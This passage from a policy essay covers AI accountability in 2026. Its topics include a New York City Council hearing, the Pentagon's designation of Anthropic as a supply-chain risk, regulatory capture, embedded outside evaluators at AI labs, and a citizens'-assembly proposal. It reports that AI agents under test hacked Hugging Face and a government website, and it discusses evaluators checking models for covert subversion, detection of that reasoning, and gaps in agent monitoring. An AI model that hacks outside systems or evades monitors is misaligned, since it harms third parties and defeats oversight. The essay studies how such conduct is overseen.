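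Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that humans could keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best," according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

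Menin's criticism was somewhat unfair, because nobody can reliably calculate such a probability, and a precise answer would have been more misleading than "I don't know." But a company that can't estimate the risk has to explain how it decides that a model is safe enough to train, and Dwyer's reply left out that explanation, which the Council needed most. Better questions would have been what evidence OpenAI requires before it considers the case for control extremely strong, who checks that evidence, and whether any model has failed.

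The Council also asked who would be legally liable if a model caused serious financial harm or death. Menin appeared frustrated by the lack of direct answers. Alice Friend of Google supported a comprehensive federal framework and said that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with AI. That is true, but it does not settle who is liable when a criminal misuses a model or an AI agent does something nobody told it to do.

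Former employees gave the Council a very different account. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that the companies moved fast and fixed things later, which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. When Menin asked how to balance safety against competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, answered that a "misaligned" AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, would be everyone's adversary. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called for more transparency and slower development. The witnesses had inside experience and were under oath to be honest, but that does not make their forecasts accurate. Their descriptions of how the companies work are easier to check, because other employees can confirm or dispute them.

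John Stuart Mill wanted elected representatives to demand explanations in public and condemn bad ones, and Council members did both at the hearing. The hearing only partly met Bovens's conditions, because the Council could not dismiss anyone or delay a model. Its main possible consequence was legislation. The Council was considering ten bills, including proposals to require outside approval for AI systems in the city, make companies disclose information about their tools, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. If the maximum fine were as low as California's, even half of it might not persuade an employee to report wrongdoing who risked losing far more in company shares.

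No law or company policy had changed by the end of the hearing, but the companies had put answers on a public record that councillors can use against them later. If OpenAI trains a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it, the Council can cite Dwyer's own standard. The Council would still need someone who can examine the evidence, because councillors cannot tell from testimony alone whether the case is strong.

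## 2026: the government as overseer and as a possible abuser

An overseer that could examine a developer's evidence and stop a release would have great power over a very valuable industry. It could use that power to protect the public, but also to reward friendly companies, punish critics, or make a developer remove safeguards that officials find inconvenient. The argument for protecting the public against abuse concerns unchecked power in general, so it applies to the overseer as well as to the company.

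### Madison on controlling the controllers

James Madison addressed this problem in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. He argued that people need a government because they are not angels, and that the government needs controls because those who run it are not angels either. A constitution therefore has to let the government control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself."

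Madison considered elections the main control, but thought experience had shown they were not enough. He wanted to divide power among several branches and give the officials in each the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Officials who enjoy their powers will defend them, so the arrangement does not require them to be virtuous. Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members, and should not depend on the others for its pay. The states and the national government would also check each other.

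James Mill complained that under the British constitution, any two powers would gain by combining against the third. His objection is fair here too, and it is most serious when one party controls several branches. Still, if Madison was right, it would be unwise to let one agency buy AI models, judge their safety and punish the companies that make them.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a customer of AI companies and does not regulate them. But in 2026 it tried to use powers against Anthropic that no ordinary customer has. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail.

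American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not change or shut down the model once it was running on the department's systems.

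That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If that is true, the department had some reason to complain that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict those operations beyond its usage policy.

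On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

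Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later took a narrower position in court, saying that defence contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

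Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, more than a thousand times the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53. The dispute was about contract terms, not a breach of any AI safety law.

### Two courts and two statutes

The department formally designated Anthropic in early March under two different statutes. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company challenged one designation in Washington, D.C., and the other in California. It has won the California case and, so far, lost the one in Washington.

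Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, and ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic, according to the court, was that it no longer trusted the company.

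Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. After Hegseth announced the designation, Michael had written a four-page memo justifying it, in which he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as further evidence that the stated security concern was a pretext. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

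The statute in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," not only by an adversary. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of a court managing military technology during a war.

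On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department thought the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case involved a different law, but it rejected the free-speech and due-process claims Anthropic made here.

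Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reading makes some practical sense, because software that refuses an order in battle is a problem for a commander whatever the supplier's motives. But unlike a saboteur, a supplier that announces its limits gives the department a chance to buy something else. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to explain why these tests would miss a hidden change. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May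 hearing, but that description would apply equally to a competitor's model.

The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.

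On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

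### Overruling a company or punishing it

On one reading, an elected government overruled an unelected company. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would decide the future of the armed forces. People who object to companies making public decisions should take this argument seriously. If Amodei may decide which lawful operations the military can carry out with AI, so may a less scrupulous executive, and voters can remove neither. Thayer (2026) made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

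This is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts office. Anthropic had no veto over the military, because the department could buy from Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

On the other reading, the government punished a company for refusing certain uses and saying so in public. The best evidence for this is the order to other agencies, the threatened boycott and the language of the announcements. A government that can ruin a supplier for keeping a safeguard can frighten other suppliers into giving up theirs. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors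 uncertain about what the government may treat as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, is hardly neutral because it backed Anthropic in court, but its members sell to the same government.

The first reading justifies ending the contract, and the second describes most of the steps that went beyond that. The designation that the appeals court upheld is harder to classify, because in practice it is close to a decision not to buy Claude, but it also marks the company as a security risk. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

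Congress is better placed than a defence secretary or a chief executive to set limits on domestic surveillance, because limits set by law would bind every supplier and every later secretary. Until Congress sets them, Anthropic's terms may protect some Americans from surveillance, but only while Anthropic keeps those terms and no competitor is willing to supply the government without them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

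On 4 October, nine days after the appeals ruling, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. On 29 September Trump had signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence," because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

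The force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force's charter requires it to recommend better responses "under existing authorities," wording that gives it no new power to inspect a model or stop a release. Lautier, in *Super Intelligence Force*, writes that the charter also requires it to prevent over-regulation, and that no budget or concrete powers came with the announcement. He dismisses the force as a publicity exercise, though the report may prove him wrong.

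The force's membership is a bigger concern. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it. In November Michael was still calling Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may be able to judge other AI questions fairly, but Madison's principle was that nobody should have to rely on an official's fairness. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its leaders would have little protection if they criticised a project the president favoured.

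Trump said the force would coordinate the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as with AI companies. This might bring in views that officials would otherwise miss, but it gives none of these groups a vote or a right to an answer.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that held back innovators. The centre continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. The new name shows what the administration wanted to emphasise, but it is poor evidence of the quality of the tests. The centre's dependence on one department matters more, because a commerce secretary can easily change its priorities.

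### Capture by the industry

Overseers can also be too friendly to the companies they oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company may gain or lose millions from a rule that costs each citizen a few cents, so the company has much more reason to lobby than any citizen does. Regulators also depend on the industry for information and often for staff, and some hope to work in it later.

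AI regulation is especially open to capture because few people understand the most capable models, and the companies can pay those people far more than a government can. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting by companies and 13 mentioned lobbying. These counts reflect the worries of informed people and do not measure how much capture there is. Capture can also produce strict rules, since large developers might welcome expensive requirements that small competitors cannot afford.

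Regulatory capture is a matter of degree, and overseers can be designed to resist it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence, and that a partly captured agency may still do more good than harm. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed countering capture by giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take violators to court. With these powers, a patients' organisation could notice that an AI regulator had stopped asking difficult questions, and take violators to court itself.

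Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the groups themselves might be captured, but a company would then have to win over both the groups and the regulator. Leaving AI developers without a regulator would be no improvement, because the companies would then control their own oversight completely. But a captured agency can be worse than none if it falsely reassures the public or replaces stricter state rules with weak national ones.

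### Whether democracies can control economic power

Another doubt is that democratic governments seldom hold economic power to account. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because governments need it to invest and create jobs. Companies don't have to bribe officials, who already fear what will happen if investment falls. He concluded that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision."

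Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave this view statistical support in 2014 by examining 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no influence on whether a change happened. A government that listens mainly to the affluent would be a poor check on companies the affluent own.

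J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien read the same data differently in 2017. They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. This advantage is small, but counting all proposals equally could hide middle-income Americans' defeats on the questions that matter most to the rich. The count also leaves out proposals that never reached the agenda, where Lindblom would expect business to have much of its influence.

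The best reply is to point to cases in which governments did act. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and the European Union has fined American technology companies billions of euros. Anthropic's dispute is a less comfortable example. The government was willing to threaten heavy losses for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion by November, so it clearly had power over the company. But it used that power to get the product it wanted rather than to make the company answer to the public.

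### Whom people trust

Surveys suggest that many people distrust both the companies and the government. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed between August and October, the figures were 53% for the government and 55% for companies.

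When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government, which was then led by a Republican president. An overseer controlled by the president may therefore gain trust among one party's supporters and lose it among the other's whenever the presidency passes from one party to the other, even if its work stays the same.

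Support is higher for independent overseers than for the government. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk of harm.

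All four surveys took place before the dispute over Claude became public, and opinions may have changed since. Respondents can also easily favour "independent experts" when a survey does not say who would appoint or pay them. But the answers are fairly consistent with the protective rationale, because people want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous product and many would rather not leave the testing to politicians or companies.

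### What protection requires

Protecting people from both companies and governments requires several overseers that do not all answer to the same person. State, federal and European authorities already divide some of the work. This division is expensive, and each body may assume that another is watching. But a president who controls a federal agency cannot order the European Commission or California's Attorney General to ignore what they find. A federal law that replaced the state regimes would need to give its own institutions some of this independence.

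The powers should also be divided, so that an agency that wants a model for its own operations can neither decide whether the model is safe enough to release nor punish the developer for refusing the agency. The power to stop a release is less dangerous than the power to tell a company what to build, because officials cannot use it to directly force anyone to remove a safeguard. They could still offer to approve one model if the company drops its restrictions on another.

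Courts are the main defence against such abuse, but the two Anthropic cases show that they offer only partial protection. Lin stopped the broadest measures within a month, while the Washington designation stayed in force throughout the litigation. Judges often defer to the government on national security and are not equipped to decide whether a model is safe, but they can check whether an overseer had legal authority, heard the company and gave its real reasons. The statute in Lin's case required a written finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the department lost partly because it did not show that it had considered any.

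Courts can do this only if officials have to disclose their reasoning. Anthropic received the documents behind one designation only after it sued. If an overseer stopped the model with ambiguous test results, it should publish what worried it, what the company replied and what evidence would change its mind. It could withhold dangerous technical details from the public but show them to a judge and a legislative committee. It should also have to publish its reasons for allowing a release, because a captured overseer is more likely to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

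## July to December 2026: outside evaluators and the proposal for a citizens' assembly

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No American regulator had clear authority to hold back a model at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that more admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control."

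Anyone who wanted to know what the agents had done had to ask OpenAI. The company let two non-profit organisations investigate: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI may simply have made mistakes in a hurry, but outsiders noticed the gaps, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's first account of its own accident.

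### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI within hours. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence."

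This went well beyond earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, using their own methods to check, for example, whether a model would deceive its overseers. Those testers examined the model they were given, while an embedded evaluator can also watch how staff train a model and decide what to do with it.

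Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding," but no court can enforce it. The signatories also left open how the evaluations should work, so a company could claim to have kept its word however little access it gave evaluators.

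Professional model evaluators had already published stricter terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations initially signed it, and the number of signatories later passed 200.

- No AI company should own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
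- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree openly.
- Evaluators should be free to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only what would harm interests such as security or privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unwelcome conclusion.
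- They should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and talk to staff alone.

Some of the signatories were partly bargaining for themselves, because they work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which have since made agreements with the companies. The conditions still cover what an overseer needs under the protective rationale, except the power to stop anything.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

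On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Faculty's access would be "comparable to an employee's," though the companies had not settled the details.

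Anthropic is paying for this work, but thinks governments or a common pool should fund it in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Forum's conditions permit a fee that does not depend on the findings. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust AI companies.

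METR's arrangement is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains.

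METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators at the middle level will get less information but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

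METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of a model. METR needs the access to do this work, though it could give up the tokens.

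Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank inspectors are there by law and report to an authority that can give the bank orders.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

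OpenAI had tried a version of this before Altman's pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

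On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
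2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim is closest to what went wrong in the summer, and Apollo can check it against records of what the models did. The second is harder to confirm, because a model that shows no subversion in a test may be loyal or may have recognised the test.

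METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring again. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended, and report what those tests leave out.

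Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a contractor who helps correct the training is poorly placed to judge the result.

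The table compares the best-documented agreement at each company with the Forum's conditions.

| | Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Same as senior risk staff | Roughly the same as risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one-to-one | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
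| Publishing | Full editorial control | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redactions | Narrow and time-limited | Narrow, and METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

The limits on talking to staff are the most serious weakness of Apollo's agreement. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with doubts about a test will probably not raise them on those terms. Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

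Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, added that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships (NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

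Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to Amodei's pledge, but its agreement with SecureBio does not. OpenAI's agreements fall short of "employee-like access" by any ordinary reading, because evaluators need permission to talk to OpenAI's staff and few employees do. Mowshowitz still welcomes these agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI made them voluntarily. But he points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which is much harder to satisfy.

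OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, though this does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what outside investigations require. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

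### Who controls the report

The companies had been less generous in private than in public. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

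The companies have reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could take them to a rival, and an evaluator's own security may be worse than the company's. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one of them, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. The companies discussed forbidding evaluators at one company to work at another at the same time, which would protect secrets without hindering evaluations much. They also discussed having their staff observe the evaluators at work, which would make private conversations with employees impossible.

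Trade secrets are also hard to separate from information about risks. If an unusual training method made a model deceptive, the method would be both a trade secret and the main finding. A company could redact it in good faith and leave readers unable to tell whether the problem is likely to return.

Evaluators can also censor themselves. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stand by their findings. But they also acknowledged that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a fear that developers would be less willing to invite evaluators after future accidents. An editorial clause cannot remove this pressure as long as the company decides which evaluators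 to invite back.

METR takes no fee from developers, but it still needs their goodwill to get access. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove that need, but even the audits that Illinois will require let the developer choose the auditor.

### What evaluators have found

Most of the published findings come from work that began before the autumn agreements. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. NPR also cites a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models as an example of what outside scrutiny has made public. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March 2027.

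The pilot achieved what Bovens calls learning, since OpenAI got accurate criticism and acted on it. It did much less for popular control, because only OpenAI received the full report. Restricting the report may be right while a weakness is unrepaired, but once OpenAI had made the repairs, a legislature or regulator should have been able to read all of it.

None of the terms the companies have announced would let an evaluator stop a decision. If Apollo's team concluded that OpenAI's next model was secretly working against its makers, they could tell OpenAI, argue about redactions and publish their findings, but OpenAI could release the model in the meantime.

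### An assembly to set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, responded to the September pledges with a different proposal. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call for a citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most capable AI should advance. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

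Landemore and Tang start by noting that several chief executives say they want to slow down, but nobody does. Each company fears losing its lead to the others, and the United States and China fear losing theirs to each other. The two races are connected because American companies and officials use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding regulation.

Landemore and Tang think this race is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and chases the hare only if he expects someone else to leave. Many people instead treat such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do.

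For example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to a company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that all the others slow down, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, which is more than 2 only when *p* is above two-thirds. A company with one rival that has a 90% chance of slowing down should therefore slow down too. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the company should race. In this example, a little doubt about each rival is enough to cause a race even though every company would prefer a shared slowdown.

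Better information can therefore lead the players in a stag hunt to cooperate without anyone forcing them. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators may supply the verification, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. OpenAI could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had chosen a convenient threshold, and the Chinese government has even less reason to rely on a Californian organisation working in a Californian office. The citizens' assembly is meant to be a witness that all the rivals can believe because it belongs to none of them.

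The argument holds only if its assumption about what the companies want is correct. If an executive thinks being alone in front is worth 4, more than the 3 from a shared slowdown, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. He would then race even if a perfectly trusted witness confirmed that the others had stopped. Amodei and Altman have both said they would prefer to slow down together, but their companies' attempts to control what evaluators publish suggest that a competitive advantage still matters to them a great deal.

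Much of this case is about trust between rivals, and it would hold even if no company had ever abused its power and the assembly did nothing to educate its members. A slower race might well protect the public, but rivals in a stag hunt need only a credible witness, which does not have to be a group of ordinary people. An inspectorate staffed jointly by American and Chinese engineers might reassure both governments more, because the engineers could read the evidence themselves. One advantage of an assembly chosen by lot is that neither government can easily fill it with loyalists. Still, somebody has to run the lottery and choose the experts who brief the members, and members from a country that punishes dissent may not feel free to vote against their government.

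### Expertise, speed, mandate and enforcement

An assembly of ordinary people could not tell from raw test results whether a model is dangerous. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August 2026, suggests a sensible division of work. An assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, which rarely requires diagnosing an urgent technical fault. The essay would also let an assembly judge afterwards whether institutions had acted on those values, but would leave emergencies and secret information to others. How fast AI should advance is partly a question of values, because the answer depends on how much danger people will accept for earlier benefits. Someone with technical knowledge would have to turn that answer into a rule that a company can follow and an evaluator can check.

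Assembly members can also learn about AI before they make decisions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American council of 100 people, chosen by lot, who would study AI for three months before serving two-year terms. They would select three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic writes for Claude, from drafts submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. Three months would prepare members much better than a weekend, but the Commerce Department's testing centre would help to prepare the training materials, so they would learn about AI partly from an office that answers to the president.

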